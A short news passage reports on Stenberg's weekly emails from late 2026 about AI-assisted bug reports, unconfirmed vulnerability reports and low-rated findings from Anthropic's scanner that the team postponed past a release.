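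In his weekly email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg described a growing number of bug reports from people who used AI tools but no longer claimed to have found a security problem. Volunteers, many of them also using AI, picked up the issues and proposed fixes. The team received eight vulnerability reports that week and confirmed none. Because these reports were already public issues, the team could simply relabel any that were ordinary bugs.

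Another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner arrived in the first week of December, all rated low. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026, the team postponed them until after the release on 9 December. He added that the reports had become harder to count because most people now sent them straight to GitHub.
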